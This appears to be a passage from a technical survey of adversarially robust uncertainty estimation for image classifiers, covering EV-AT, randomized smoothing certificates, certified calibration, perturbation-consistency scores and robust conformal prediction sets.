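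Sournac and colleagues prove that if no entry of η moves by more than ρ, each class probability changes by a factor of at most e^(2ρ). Training encourages a small ρ but doesn't guarantee one. The result helps explain how a method that keeps outputs steady can also flag errors. Suppose there are two classes and ρ is 0.4. A clean picture with a probability of 0.95 for the correct class can fall only to 0.90. One that starts at 0.60 can fall to 0.40, which makes the label wrong, but with a confidence of only 0.60. A threshold of 0.7 would accept the first picture and reject the second. The threshold doesn't help with clean pictures that the classifier already mislabels with high confidence, since keeping the output steady preserves those mistakes.

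### How large is the gain?

On CIFAR-10 with the larger architecture, averaged over the augmentations and over clean and attacked pictures, EV-AT had an AUGRC of 6.52%, compared with 7.68% for TRADES-AWP, the best existing method. Accuracy rose from 70.29% to 71.84%. Better ranking accounts for part of the gain, since in the table above EV-AT made slightly more errors under AutoAttack than IKL-AT but still had a lower AUGRC.

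The advantage is smaller in some other tests. On CIFAR-100 with basic augmentation, IKL-AT beat EV-AT on both accuracy and AUGRC (17.52% against 18.02%). With the smaller architecture on CIFAR-10, ordinary adversarial training had a slightly better AUGRC under two of the four augmentations.

The supplement also compares all methods using entropy as the uncertainty score. The existing methods' results on clean pictures stay the same, but EV-AT's AUGRC with Cutout rises from 2.64% to 2.85%, which suggests that the main results used a different score for EV-AT. With entropy, EV-AT's AUGRC under PGD is 13.14%, against 13.41% for TRADES-AWP. With AugMix, the figures are 13.16% and 13.28%, a difference much smaller than the variation between random seeds for TRADES-AWP. Most of EV-AT's advantage in this comparison comes from clean pictures.

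The ablation, in which Sournac and colleagues removed or replaced one component at a time, used AugMix and again averaged over clean and attacked pictures:

| Version | Accuracy (%) | AUGRC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full EV-AT | 71.51 | 6.67 |
| Without the term D | 20.11 | 37.67 |
| Without weight perturbation | 68.46 | 8.21 |
| Cross-entropy instead of L_EV | 69.56 | 7.88 |
| D applied to α instead of its logarithm | 67.32 | 10.26 |
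| Ordinary label attack during training | 71.26 | 6.38 |

Removing D removes the whole defence, so the collapse in that row is expected. Without weight perturbation, EV-AT's AUGRC is worse than the 7.93% that ordinary adversarial training achieved with the same augmentation. The most surprising result is in the last row, where training against an ordinary attack on the label produced better uncertainty estimates than training against the attack on the evidence. The benefit seems to come from the evidential loss and the logarithmic alignment, with help from weight perturbation, and not from the attack on the evidence.

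No attack in the evaluation targeted the rejection score. The paper and its supplement test the models with AutoAttack and with PGD at 20 and 100 steps, and describe the attack on the evidence only as part of training. The results therefore show how well EV-AT ranks errors when an attacker tries only to change labels, but not when the attacker also lowers the entropy of wrong labels, which is the adaptive attack that matters for selective prediction.

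### How far the two papers conflict

The measurements are compatible because the two studies tested different things. Ledda and colleagues used attacks that targeted the entropy and measured how far it moved, but they did not check whether wrong labels remained more uncertain than correct ones. Sournac and colleagues did check this, but their attacks targeted only the labels.

The two measures can favour opposite methods. Cui's model, which has one of the narrowest spans in the RobustBench tests, comes from the paper that introduced the IKL loss, but IKL-AT was among the weaker methods at ranking its errors in the benchmark. Engstrom's model, adversarially trained on the original data alone, had one of the widest spans, yet AT ranked its errors best among the existing methods. The models in the two papers differ in architecture and training data, so this is only suggestive, but it's what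 one would expect if some methods narrow the span by making all outputs less confident.

The spans support the claim that adversarial training limits how far an attacker can move the entropy. The disagreement is over whether robust models therefore need no separate defence for their uncertainty, which the spans do not support. Testing this broader claim would require raising the entropy of correct labels and lowering that of wrong ones on the benchmark's models, then measuring AUGRC. The nearest existing evidence, Galil and El-Yaniv's attack on an adversarially trained network, is discouraging, because the training helped against very small changes but not against larger ones.

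## Can a bound on the confidence be proved?

Ledda and colleagues measured how far their attacks moved the entropy of robust classifiers, but a stronger attack might move it further. A certificate is a proof that an output stays within given limits throughout a perturbation ball, whatever the attack. The usual way to obtain one for large networks is randomized smoothing, which runs the classifier on many noisy copies of each input and averages the outputs.

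### How averaging over noise limits the change

Take a picture x with colour values from 0 to 1, and add to each value an independent random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Run the classifier on many such copies, and average the probabilities it gives to one class. Call the average p. If someone moves x by an ℓ2 distance of at most r, the new average is at least

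Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

Here Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With a plus sign instead of the minus, the same formula gives the highest possible average. For p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, the limits are:

| Distance r | Lowest possible average | Highest possible average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.9995 |

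The bound holds because the distributions of noisy copies of x and of the altered picture x′ overlap. Any noisy picture that could come from x′ could also come from x, though with a different probability, so the classifier can't behave completely differently on the two sets of copies.

The worst case is a classifier whose average is 0.9 at x and as low as possible at x′. It gives the class a probability of 0 on the noisy pictures that most favour x′ over x, and 1 on the rest. With normal noise, a flat boundary at right angles to the line from x to x′ separates the two groups. An average of 0.9 puts this boundary 1.28 standard deviations from x, which is a distance of 0.64 when σ = 0.5. If x′ is 0.25 closer to the boundary, it is 0.78 standard deviations away, and 78% of the noisy pictures around it still get a probability of 1, so the average at x′ is 0.78. No classifier with an average of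 0.9 at x can have a lower average at x′, so the bound requires no other knowledge of the network.

A class with more than half the probability must be the label. In the example, the class is guaranteed more than half until r = 0.64. In general, the guarantee holds until r = σΦ⁻¹(p), which is called the certified radius. Cohen and colleagues introduced this form of the method in 2019. They counted votes instead of averaging probabilities, so each noisy copy votes for one class and p is the winning class's share of the votes.

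The system can't process every possible noisy copy, so it has to estimate p. *Robust and Accurate* (2022) describes a procedure in which the system draws a few copies to choose the class, then many more to calculate a lower bound on the true vote share that holds with high probability. If that bound is above one half, it determines the radius. Otherwise the system abstains. The proof is therefore statistical, and researchers usually accept a 0.1% chance of error per input.

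### The price of a larger radius

The bound depends on r/σ, so doubling the noise level σ doubles the radius r for the same p. But more noise also hides more of the picture. Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, tested 22 smoothed classifiers on the CIFAR-10 test set. For each noise level and radius, the table gives the highest percentage of pictures that any one classifier labeled correctly with a certificate for that radius.

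| Noise σ | Radius 0.05 | Radius 0.20 | Radius 0.50 | Radius 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 84 | 77 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 77 | 70 | 58 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 66 | 60 | 50 | 37 |
| 1.00 | 46 | 44 | 39 | 31 |

The first column is close to ordinary accuracy, because a change of 0.05 is tiny. Its values fall by almost half as the noise increases. The zeros appear because the number of sampled copies limits the radius that can be proved. Even if 100,000 copies all vote for the same class, they only show that its true share is above 0.99993, which limits the radius to 3.8σ. With 1,950 copies and the same 0.1% chance of error, the limit is about 2.7σ.

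These radii are small compared with the attacks in earlier sections. With σ = 0.5, a class would need to win more than 99.97% of the votes for a CIFAR-10 label to be certified at an ℓ2 distance of 1.74, the distance produced by changing every colour value by 8/255. For a 224 × 224 ImageNet picture, a radius of 0.14 allows every colour value to change by less than a tenth of a brightness level, or a single value by about 36 levels.

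Smoothing also takes a lot of computation. Emde and colleagues ran the network 100,000 times per picture, and smoothing took about 3,200 of the roughly 5,000 GPU hours in their experiments. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) uses 2,000 runs per picture as its reference point and proposes certificates that need less computation, but whose guarantee holds only on average over inputs.

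### Certifying the confidence itself

Counting votes discards the classifier's confidence, since a copy on which the class has a probability of 0.51 counts as much as one with 0.99. If the classifier assigns 95% of the copies to the same one of two classes, the certified radius is large, though the classifier may have been unsure on every copy. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) compared the radius with the softmax score for two networks with σ = 0.25 and found very little correlation. Many ImageNet pictures had a large radius and a low score, while some CIFAR-10 pictures had a small radius and a high score.

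Kumar and colleagues therefore average the probabilities, as in the example above, and certify that average. They also improve the bound by recording how the probabilities are distributed across the noisy copies. The basic bound has to allow for a classifier that outputs only 0 or 1, and the recorded values may rule that out. Let s₁, s₂ and so on be increasing probability levels, with s₀ = 0, and let Pⱼ be the share of copies on which the class gets at least sⱼ. The average at any picture within distance r is then at least

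Σⱼ (sⱼ − sⱼ₋₁) · Φ(Φ⁻¹(Pⱼ) − r/σ)

Suppose confidence in the class is 0.6 on half the copies and 1.0 on the other half, for an average of 0.8. With σ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, the basic bound is 0.63. The improved bound is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.31 = 0.72, because confidence is at least 0.6 on every copy. Both figures ignore sampling error. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the improved bound certified clearly more pictures at a given confidence and radius.

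A deployed system receives only the altered picture, but because distance is symmetric, the same bound also limits the smoothed probability of the original. If the received picture has a smoothed probability of 0.78, σ is 0.5, and the attacker moved the picture by at most 0.25, the system can report that the original's smoothed probability was between 0.61 and 0.90.

The interval bounds how far an attacker can have moved the confidence, but it doesn't bound the probability that the label is correct. Kumar and colleagues say that their method gives no guarantee about calibration, so the original 0.90 may have been far too high.

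### Certified calibration

Emde and colleagues ask how badly calibrated a smoothed classifier could become if an attacker altered every input in a test set by at most R. They count only inputs whose label is certified at R, so the attacker can change the classifier's confidence in these labels but not the labels.

They use a version of the Brier score that looks only at the predicted class. Let c be 1 if the label is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let z be the confidence. The score is the average of (c − z)². If the certificate keeps z between l and u, the attacker does the most damage by lowering the confidence of every correct label to l and raising that of every wrong one to u. The certified Brier score is therefore

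(1/N) · [ Σ over correct labels of (1 − l)² + Σ over wrong labels of u² ]

Suppose ten inputs all have a confidence of 0.9, and nine of the labels are correct. With σ = 0.5 and R = 0.25, each confidence can move between 0.78 and 0.96. The score is 0.09 without an attack and at most 0.135 with one.

The ECE is harder to bound because it depends on how inputs fall into bins. In the example, the ECE starts at zero. If the attacker lowers the confidence in the nine correct labels to 0.78 and raises it in the wrong one to 0.96, they land in different bins and the ECE becomes 0.29. If one wide bin held all ten inputs, these changes would partly cancel and the ECE would be 0.10. Lowering all ten confidences to 0.78 would then give a higher ECE, 0.12, so the confidences that maximize the Brier score don't always maximize the ECE.

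Emde and colleagues therefore search over the confidences and the bins together. Let aₙₘ be 1 if input n is in bin m and 0 otherwise, and let zₙₘ be its confidence if it is in that bin. They maximize

(1/N) · Σₘ | Σₙ aₙₘ (cₙ − zₙₘ) |

Each input must be in exactly one bin, and its confidence must lie both in that bin and in its certified interval. Finding the highest calibration error under these constraints is a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. A solver for this program found calibration errors up to about 0.2 higher than a competing gradient method did.

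The approximate certified calibration error is an estimate of the worst case, not a proven limit. The true worst case could be higher, because the solver may miss the maximum, or lower, because an attacker may be unable to push every confidence to the end of its interval.

The Brier score does supply a proven ceiling, apart from sampling error. The ECE can't exceed the average gap between confidence and correctness, and that average can't exceed the square root of the average squared gap. The square root of the certified Brier score is therefore an upper limit on the ECE. For the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, the figures are:

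| Radius | Labels certified and correct | Certified Brier score | Approximate certified ECE | Ceiling on the ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.29 |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 0.109 | 0.278 | 0.33 |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 0.289 | 0.493 | 0.54 |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 0.363 | 0.564 | 0.60 |

At the two larger radii, the solver's result is within about 0.05 of the proven upper bound, so it must be close to the true maximum. But a guarantee that the ECE stays below 0.6 is nearly useless. The solver's result is low enough to be of practical interest only at a radius of 0.05, where the proven bound is much higher. Each row also covers a different set of images, since fewer labels can be certified at larger radii.

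Certified calibration applies to a whole test set and doesn't bound the error for any one input. In the example with ten inputs, the certified Brier score is 0.135, yet the one wrong label can have a confidence of 0.96. A certified ECE of 0.11 doesn't mean that a confidence of 0.9 on a particular picture is within 0.11 of the right probability. Calculating either figure also requires knowing which of the classifier's labels are correct, which nobody knows for a new input.

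### Training for a better certificate

Emde and colleagues also tried to improve these figures through training. Their method, adversarial calibration training, fine-tunes a smoothed classifier on altered pictures, but chooses the alterations that most increase the Brier score or the ECE rather than the usual loss. The network still learns to give the correct class a high probability on these pictures.

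As a control, they trained the same classifiers further against the ordinary attack. The table shows the approximate certified ECE on CIFAR-10. Each figure is the best among models with similar certified accuracy.

| Radius | Starting models | More ordinary training | Training against Brier attack | Training against ECE attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.109 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.101 |
| 0.20 | 0.278 | 0.272 | 0.271 | 0.272 |
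| 0.50 | 0.493 | 0.427 | 0.413 | 0.422 |
| 1.00 | 0.564 | 0.517 | 0.521 | 0.471 |

Most of the improvement at a radius of 0.50 came from the additional training, whichever attack it used. The new method has a clear advantage only at 1.00, where training against the ECE attack lowered the error to 0.471, compared with 0.517 for further ordinary training. On ImageNet, the gain over the starting models was only one or two percentage points.

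### A stable label can be wrong

If a classifier labels every picture "cat" with a confidence of 1, no change to the input can alter its label or confidence. It therefore has a perfect certificate, even though it mislabels every picture of a dog.

Real classifiers have the same problem to a lesser degree. In Zargarbashi and colleagues' ImageNet test, randomized smoothing with σ = 0.5 certified the labels of 70.06% of pictures at a radius of 0.14, but only 56.08% had a label that was both certified and correct. So about one in five certified labels was wrong, and the certificate guaranteed that they would stay wrong under any change to the picture within that radius.

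A certificate rules out errors caused by an attack within the certified radius. Suppose a system accepts only labels certified at radius r, and an attacker has moved the picture by at most r. Every accepted label is then the one the system would have given to the original picture, so the attacker can make the system abstain but can't add a new mistake. The remaining mistakes are those the smoothed classifier makes on clean pictures, and a bound on how much its output can change doesn't help find them.

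In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) trained classifiers to sort retinal scans into four categories and tested whether the labels survived small changes such as slight blurring. One network kept its label in 91% of these tests but was right on only 63% of the scans. It recognized just 12% of scans showing drusen, a type of deposit under the retina, and its wrong labels for these scans were as stable as any others. Scans showing drusen made up 8% of the training set but a quarter of the test set, so part of the problem was that the network had learned too low a base rate for them. Correcting for this difference in frequency closed about 40% of the gap between stability and accuracy, averaged over the models tested.

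### Does stability add anything to the confidence?

Stability might be useful evidence even though it doesn't prove that a label is right. Kalita and Singh tested this without certificates by applying six mild changes to each picture: a two-degree rotation, more brightness, more contrast, noise, blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score combines the share of changes that leave the label the same with how little the confidence moves.

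On clean pictures, the score separated correct from wrong labels less well than the confidence it was meant to improve on, with an AUROC of 0.904 compared with 0.920 for 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Kalita and Singh explain that a change can flip the label only if it moves the logits far enough to close the gap between the top two, and the clean output already shows the size of that gap. Stability can therefore add information only if the logits of wrongly labeled pictures move further than those of correctly labeled pictures with the same gap. Among pictures with similar gaps, they found that the size of the movement separated correct from wrong labels with an AUROC of 0.515, hardly better than chance.

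The result was different for attacked pictures, because an attack makes the confidence misleading. Under PGD with a limit of 2/255, the consistency score separated clean from attacked pictures with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for confidence. With a limit of 8/255, the AUROC was 0.73 for consistency and 0.02 for confidence. PGD had pushed the pictures into regions where the network was very confident but a little blur or compression often changed the label.

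Kalita and Singh then attacked four of the networks with knowledge of the score. The attack lowered the probability of the correct class and also, with a weight λ, rewarded stability under the six changes. The results for a limit of 8/255 were:

| Weight λ | Attacks that changed the label | Consistency AUROC, attacked against clean | Consistency AUROC, wrong against correct | Confidence AUROC, wrong against correct |
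|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 86% | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 9% | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.43 |

With λ = 5, the consistency score failed completely to detect tampering, but few of the altered pictures had a new label. The fourth column matters more to someone deciding whether to trust a label. The consistency score still ranked most wrong labels below correct ones, while at the two lower weights confidence almost always ranked wrong labels above correct ones.

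This is encouraging, but the test used only one attack formula, with three weights. An attacker could first find a wrong label and then use further steps to make it stable, as Feng and colleagues did with the uncertainty of Bayesian networks. Kalita and Singh didn't try such stronger attacks and don't claim that the score is robust. The six fixed changes check only a few points near the picture, so a wrong label could stay the same under all of them.

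## What can conformal methods guarantee when the input has been attacked?

A certificate limits how far a classifier's output can move, but it doesn't link that output to the correct label. Conformal prediction provides that link by checking the classifier on labelled examples. It replaces the single label and its confidence with a prediction set, a list of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The size of the set measures uncertainty, since a clear picture may get one label and a doubtful picture several.

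### How split conformal prediction works

The most common version, split conformal prediction, works with any trained classifier. Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, describe it as follows. The user chooses an error rate α and sets aside a calibration set of n labelled examples that played no part in training. The system then does three things:

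1. For each calibration example, it computes a score that is high when the classifier gives the correct label little support. A common choice is one minus the probability of the correct label.
2. It sorts the n scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
3. For a new input, it computes the score of every possible label and puts all labels with scores at or below the threshold into the set.

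With 99 calibration examples and an error rate of 10%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.80, a label needs a probability of at least 0.20 to enter the set. When the classifier gives five classes probabilities of 0.55, 0.22, 0.12, 0.07 and 0.04, the set contains the first two.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means every ordering of the 99 calibration examples and the new example is equally probable. Independent draws from the same source have this property. The score of the new example's correct label is then equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. The set includes the correct label if its score is among the 90 lowest, which has a probability of 90%, or at least 90% if some scores are tied.

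The argument does not require the classifier's probabilities to be accurate. If they are poor, the calibration scores are high, the threshold rises and the sets grow, but the coverage (the share of sets that contain the correct label) stays at 90%.

That 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the user might have drawn. With 99 examples, the true coverage for one calibration set typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points, and with 999 examples by about 1. The number of examples also limits α, which can't be below 1/(n + 1), or 1% with 99 examples.

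### What an attack changes

An attacker alters the new input to raise the score of its correct label, while the calibration examples stay clean. The new score is no longer equally likely to take each place in the ranking, so the proof fails.

If an attack can raise the correct label's score by up to 0.15, a label with a clean score of 0.70 can move to 0.85, above the threshold of 0.80, and drop out of the prediction set. The correct label is certain to stay in the set only if its clean score is at most 0.65. If 78 of the 99 calibration scores are that low, coverage under attack can fall to about 78%. A stronger attack that pushes every correct label's score above 0.80 would reduce coverage to zero.

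The usual remedy is to give each label the benefit of the doubt. If x̃ is the received input, the system replaces the score s(x̃, y) with the lowest score that label y has anywhere within distance ε of x̃:

s_low(x̃, y) = min over ‖x′ − x̃‖ ≤ ε of s(x′, y)

It then puts every label whose s_low is at or below the original threshold into the set. The clean input lies within ε of x̃, so s_low can't exceed the clean score of the correct label, meaning the label inherited from the clean input. The robust set therefore contains the correct label whenever the ordinary set for the clean input would, which happens at least 90% of the time.

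If no score can change by more than 0.15 within the ball, a system can subtract 0.15 from every score or, equivalently, raise the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95. The set then includes every label with a probability of at least 0.05. In the example, this adds the labels with probabilities of 0.12 and 0.07, so the set contains four of the five labels.

The higher threshold admits less probable labels, which also lets an attacker make the sets larger. Since the probabilities add up to one, a set can hold at most 5 labels if each needs a probability of at least 0.20, but up to 20 if each needs only 0.05. An attacker who wants to flood human reviewers with doubtful cases can spread the probability over many labels without violating the coverage guarantee.

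Nobody can compute s_low exactly for a deep network, so every practical method uses a lower bound on it. A loose bound keeps the guarantee but adds more labels to the prediction set. In the extreme case, the set contains every class, so coverage is 100% but the set gives no information about the label. Researchers therefore compare methods by the size of their sets at a given coverage and ε.

### Bounds from noisy copies

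Gendler and colleagues (2022) were the first to define this robust form of coverage, and they based their bound on randomized smoothing. Yan, Romano and Weng (2024), in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*, explain the method, called RSCP. It averages a label's score over noisy copies of the picture and transforms the average with the inverse normal function:

s̃(x, y) = Φ⁻¹(average of s(x + noise, y))

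If the noise has standard deviation σ, moving the picture by a distance of ε changes s̃ by at most ε/σ, so RSCP raises the threshold by ε/σ.

For example, suppose the threshold corresponds to an average score of 0.80 and σ is 0.25. For ε = 0.125, the transformed threshold rises from 0.84 to 1.34, which corresponds to an average score of 0.91. A label then needs an average probability of 0.09. For ε = 0.5, the usual ℓ2 limit on RobustBench, the transformed threshold is 2.84, and a label needs an average probability of only 0.002. More noise would reduce the correction but would also lower accuracy.

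RSCP's proof assumes the average is known exactly, but the system has to estimate it from a limited number of copies. Gendler and colleagues didn't account for the estimation error, so their guarantee didn't cover the method as people would run it. Yan and colleagues fixed this with RSCP+, which adds a margin for the error and adjusts the threshold for the small chance that the margin is too narrow.

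The margin can make the prediction sets much larger. With 1,024 copies, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) places the estimate within about 0.06 of the true average with 99.9% confidence. Even if a label has a probability of zero on every copy, the bound guarantees only that its true average score is above about 0.94. If the raised threshold is higher than that, the system can't exclude any label. Jeary, Kuipers and colleagues (2024) report in *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* that RSCP+ often produces sets containing every class. Yan and colleagues proposed two ways to shrink the sets, one that transforms the scores after training and one that changes the training.

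Later work tightened the bound. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024) introduced CAS, which uses the whole distribution of the scores over the noisy copies, much as Kumar and colleagues did to certify confidence. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) reduced the score on each copy to a yes-or-no result, so that one bound applies to every input. According to Massena and colleagues, this method needs fewer copies and gives tighter bounds.

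Ghosh and colleagues (2023) weakened the guarantee. Their prediction sets are smaller because they only have to cover a chosen share of random changes to the input. An attacker doesn't pick changes at random, though, so the guarantee may not hold under attack.

### Bounds without noise

Jeary and colleagues obtain the bound from a verifier, a program that calculates proven limits on a network's outputs over a perturbation ball. The system can run the verifier on each new input to find a lower bound on every label's score. To avoid extra computation on new inputs, it can instead run the verifier only on the calibration examples, replace each score with the highest value an attack could produce, and set the threshold from these raised scores.

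Both versions work with any distance measure that the verifier supports and require no noise. However, exact limits take too long to compute for deep networks, and the faster, looser limits are practical only for small and medium-sized ones. Massena and colleagues couldn't apply the method to ImageNet.

Their own solution is to build a network whose outputs can't change quickly. A function is 1-Lipschitz if its output never moves further than its input does. Massena and colleagues constrain the layers so that each logit has this property, and they compute the score of label y from its logit f_y alone:

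s(x, y) = 1 − sigmoid((f_y(x) − b)/T)

The sigmoid function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, b shifts it, and T sets how gradually it rises. Its slope is at most 1/(4T), so a change of ε in the input can move the score by at most ε/(4T). With T = 0.1 and ε = 0.06, this limit is 0.15, the same allowance as in the example above. The system only has to subtract this number, so a robust set takes almost no more computation than an ordinary one.

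On ImageNet, with ε = 0.02 and a coverage target of 90%, the Lipschitz method gave sets that averaged 111 of the 1,000 labels. CAS with 1,024 noisy copies put all 1,000 labels in every set and took 7.9 seconds per picture, compared with 0.012 for the Lipschitz network. Because CAS is so slow, its test used only 500 pictures, but the Lipschitz method still averaged 118.5 labels when run on that many. The two methods also used different networks, so the difference in set size can't be attributed to the bounds alone.

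A set of 111 labels narrows down the possibilities, but few users could act on it. If colour values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 limit of 0.02 lets an attacker change a single colour value by only about 5 brightness levels, and only if every other value stays the same. The measured coverage was 97.4%, well above the target, so the sets were larger than these test pictures required. The method works only for ℓ2 changes and for networks with a known Lipschitz constant, which attention-based networks such as transformers generally don't have.

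### Measuring the damage to ordinary sets

A user may prefer to keep the small ordinary prediction sets and find out how far an attack could reduce their coverage. Massena and colleagues do this with a second set of labelled examples. For each example, they calculate the highest score the correct label could reach under attack, and count how often that score would still be at or below the threshold.

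Suppose that 4,000 of 5,000 examples pass this test for some ε. The observed share is 80%, and the guaranteed coverage is about 77% after allowing for chance. This guarantee holds for the calibration set in use, with a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, and applies to every attack within ε. The theorem also holds for all values of ε at once, so a user can plot guaranteed coverage against attack size.

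Gendler and colleagues had already stated a bound of this kind, but they calculated it from the same calibration data that set the threshold. Massena and colleagues show that this is a mistake similar to overfitting, which can make the bound too optimistic. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski repeated the mistake in part of one proposition in the CAS paper. This mistake is separate from the gap that Yan and colleagues found.

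### How large are the sets at the usual attack limits?

The attacks in these papers are mostly weaker than those in the rest of the literature. In *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024) point out that Gendler and colleagues used an ℓ2 limit of 0.125 on CIFAR images, a quarter of the usual 0.5. Liu and colleagues tested RSCP at the usual limit, and tested two ordinary conformal methods under PGD with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

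The classifiers in this test had no adversarial training. Coverage was good for all three methods, but the prediction sets contained nearly every class. On clean pictures, the same classifiers' sets had averaged 1.03 labels on CIFAR-10 and 2.39 on CIFAR-100. The attack had pushed the correct label so far down the ranking that only a nearly complete set could include it. For the two ordinary methods, a threshold from clean pictures would be unlikely to give good coverage, so Liu and colleagues presumably calibrated on attacked pictures.

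Adversarial training made the sets much smaller. The next table gives the average number of labels per set under AutoAttack at 8/255. AT is ordinary adversarial training, and TRADES and MART are later variants of it. Caltech256 contains photographs of objects, and CUB200 photographs of birds.

| Training | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100) | Caltech256 (about 256) | CUB200 (200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
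| AT | 2.54 | 14.29 | 23.73 | 17.75 |
| TRADES | 2.49 | 12.22 | 22.82 | 22.29 |
| MART | 3.07 | 15.26 | 28.89 | 25.01 |

Coverage was between 91.8% and 95.3% throughout. Liu and colleagues conclude that the later variants often enlarge the prediction sets even though they improve accuracy under attack. Their figures support this for MART, which was more accurate than AT and had larger sets on all four datasets. TRADES had larger sets than AT only on CUB200, where it was also less accurate.

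Accuracy and set size can diverge because accuracy depends only on whether the correct label ranks first, while set size also depends on how many wrong labels outrank it and how evenly the classifier spreads its probability. Liu and colleagues therefore add an entropy penalty to adversarial training and weight training images by the rank of the correct label. The entropy penalty clearly reduced set sizes. It also makes the classifier more confident, which would be risky if users relied on that confidence directly, but conformal calibration sets the threshold after training.

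### Calibrating on attacked pictures

If exchangeability fails because only the new input has been attacked, one remedy is to attack the calibration examples too. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian and Xing, 2025) studies how coverage changes when the attack strength differs between calibration (ε_cal) and test (ε_test). If the attack and its strength are the same for both, the scores are exchangeable again and coverage returns to 90%. Increasing ε_cal raises the threshold and therefore the coverage, while increasing ε_test lowers the coverage.

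A user who doesn't know the test attack strength, ε_test, can accept coverage within a tolerance β of the target. Qian and Xing derive the range of attack strengths that keep coverage within this tolerance, such as between 88% and 92%. To a first approximation, increasing the calibration attack strength, ε_cal, moves this range towards stronger attacks without changing its width. The width is proportional to β and shrinks if the scores are more sensitive to changes in the input.

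The tests used two networks and four image datasets. For calibration attacks of size ε_cal = 8/255, the test attacks ranged from 2/255 to 14/255, and for ε_cal = 16/255 they ranged from 10/255 to 22/255. Coverage rose with ε_cal and stayed between 88% and 92% over a range of test attacks, as the theory predicts. However, this range widened as ε_cal increased, and the theory predicts only a shift. The approximation assumes very small changes, which may explain the difference. Adversarial training again gave much smaller prediction sets.

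Qian and Xing's guarantee requires the calibration and test inputs to go through the same attack, although they describe it as independent of the particular attack. All their experiments used single-step FGSM. Suppose FGSM raises the threshold from 0.80 to 0.93. An attacker who uses PGD within the same limit might push the correct label's score to 0.97, and the prediction set would then leave that label out. The guarantee can also fail if an attacker changes the proportion of attacked inputs after calibration. Calibrating on attacked inputs takes little compute and keeps the prediction sets small, but it protects only against the expected attack on the expected proportion of inputs.

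### Controlling other kinds of error

A missing label is only one kind of error that a user might want to limit. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2022, extends the method to any loss L between 0 and 1 that never increases as the system becomes more cautious. If λ measures the caution, the system picks the smallest λ for which

(1 + Σᵢ L(xᵢ, λ)) / (n + 1) ≤ α

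where the sum runs over the calibration examples. The expected loss on a new exchangeable input is then at most α. If the loss is 1 when the set misses the correct label and 0 otherwise, this gives the same threshold as before. With n = 99 and α = 0.1, at most 9 calibration labels may lie outside their sets, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score.

In 2025, the three researchers behind CAS combined this kind of calibration with smoothing in a way that needs only one noisy copy of each input. Zargarbashi and colleagues restate the argument in their 2026 paper on cheaper certificates. The system adds independent noise to every calibration example and to the new input. The noisy inputs are still exchangeable, so the system can limit the average error rate on them to some level α′. An attack of size r can raise the error rate on any one input from p to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ), by the smoothing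 bound. To keep the average under attack at or below α, the system calibrates at the stricter level

α′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ)

With α = 10%, r = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, α′ is 3.7%. To keep 90% coverage under attack, the system therefore targets 96.3% coverage on unattacked inputs with added noise.

The argument applies a bound for single inputs to an average, which is valid because the bound is concave in p. The formula assumes the worst case, in which every input has the same error rate. If that rate is 3.7%, the attack can raise it to 10%. If instead a tenth of the inputs have an error rate of 37% and the rest have none, the attack can raise the 37% to 57%, but the average rises only to 6%.

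The stricter level soon becomes impractical. For r = 1 with the same noise, α′ is about 0.05%. The system can exclude a label only if α′ is at least 1/(n + 1), so the user would need more than 1,900 calibration examples to exclude any label at all.

### A cheap substitute for a certificate

Zargarbashi and colleagues apply this idea to certified labels. They replace smoothing's thousands of runs per picture with a quick test, the proxy, and limit how often the proxy makes a particular mistake. A false approval occurs when the attack has changed the label and the proxy approves it anyway. If f(x) is the label of the clean picture and x̃ is any altered version within distance r, the guarantee is

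P(f(x̃) ≠ f(x) and the proxy approves x̃) ≤ α

The proxy approves a label if the network gives it a probability above λ on one noisy copy of the picture. The calibration, which finds λ, needs only clean pictures without labels:

1. Run the full smoothing certificate on each of the n calibration pictures.
2. Add noise to each picture once and record the probability that the network gives to the picture's label.
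3. Count the pictures for which the certificate fails but the recorded probability is above λ.
4. Choose the lowest λ for which (1 + count)/(n + 1) is at most α′.

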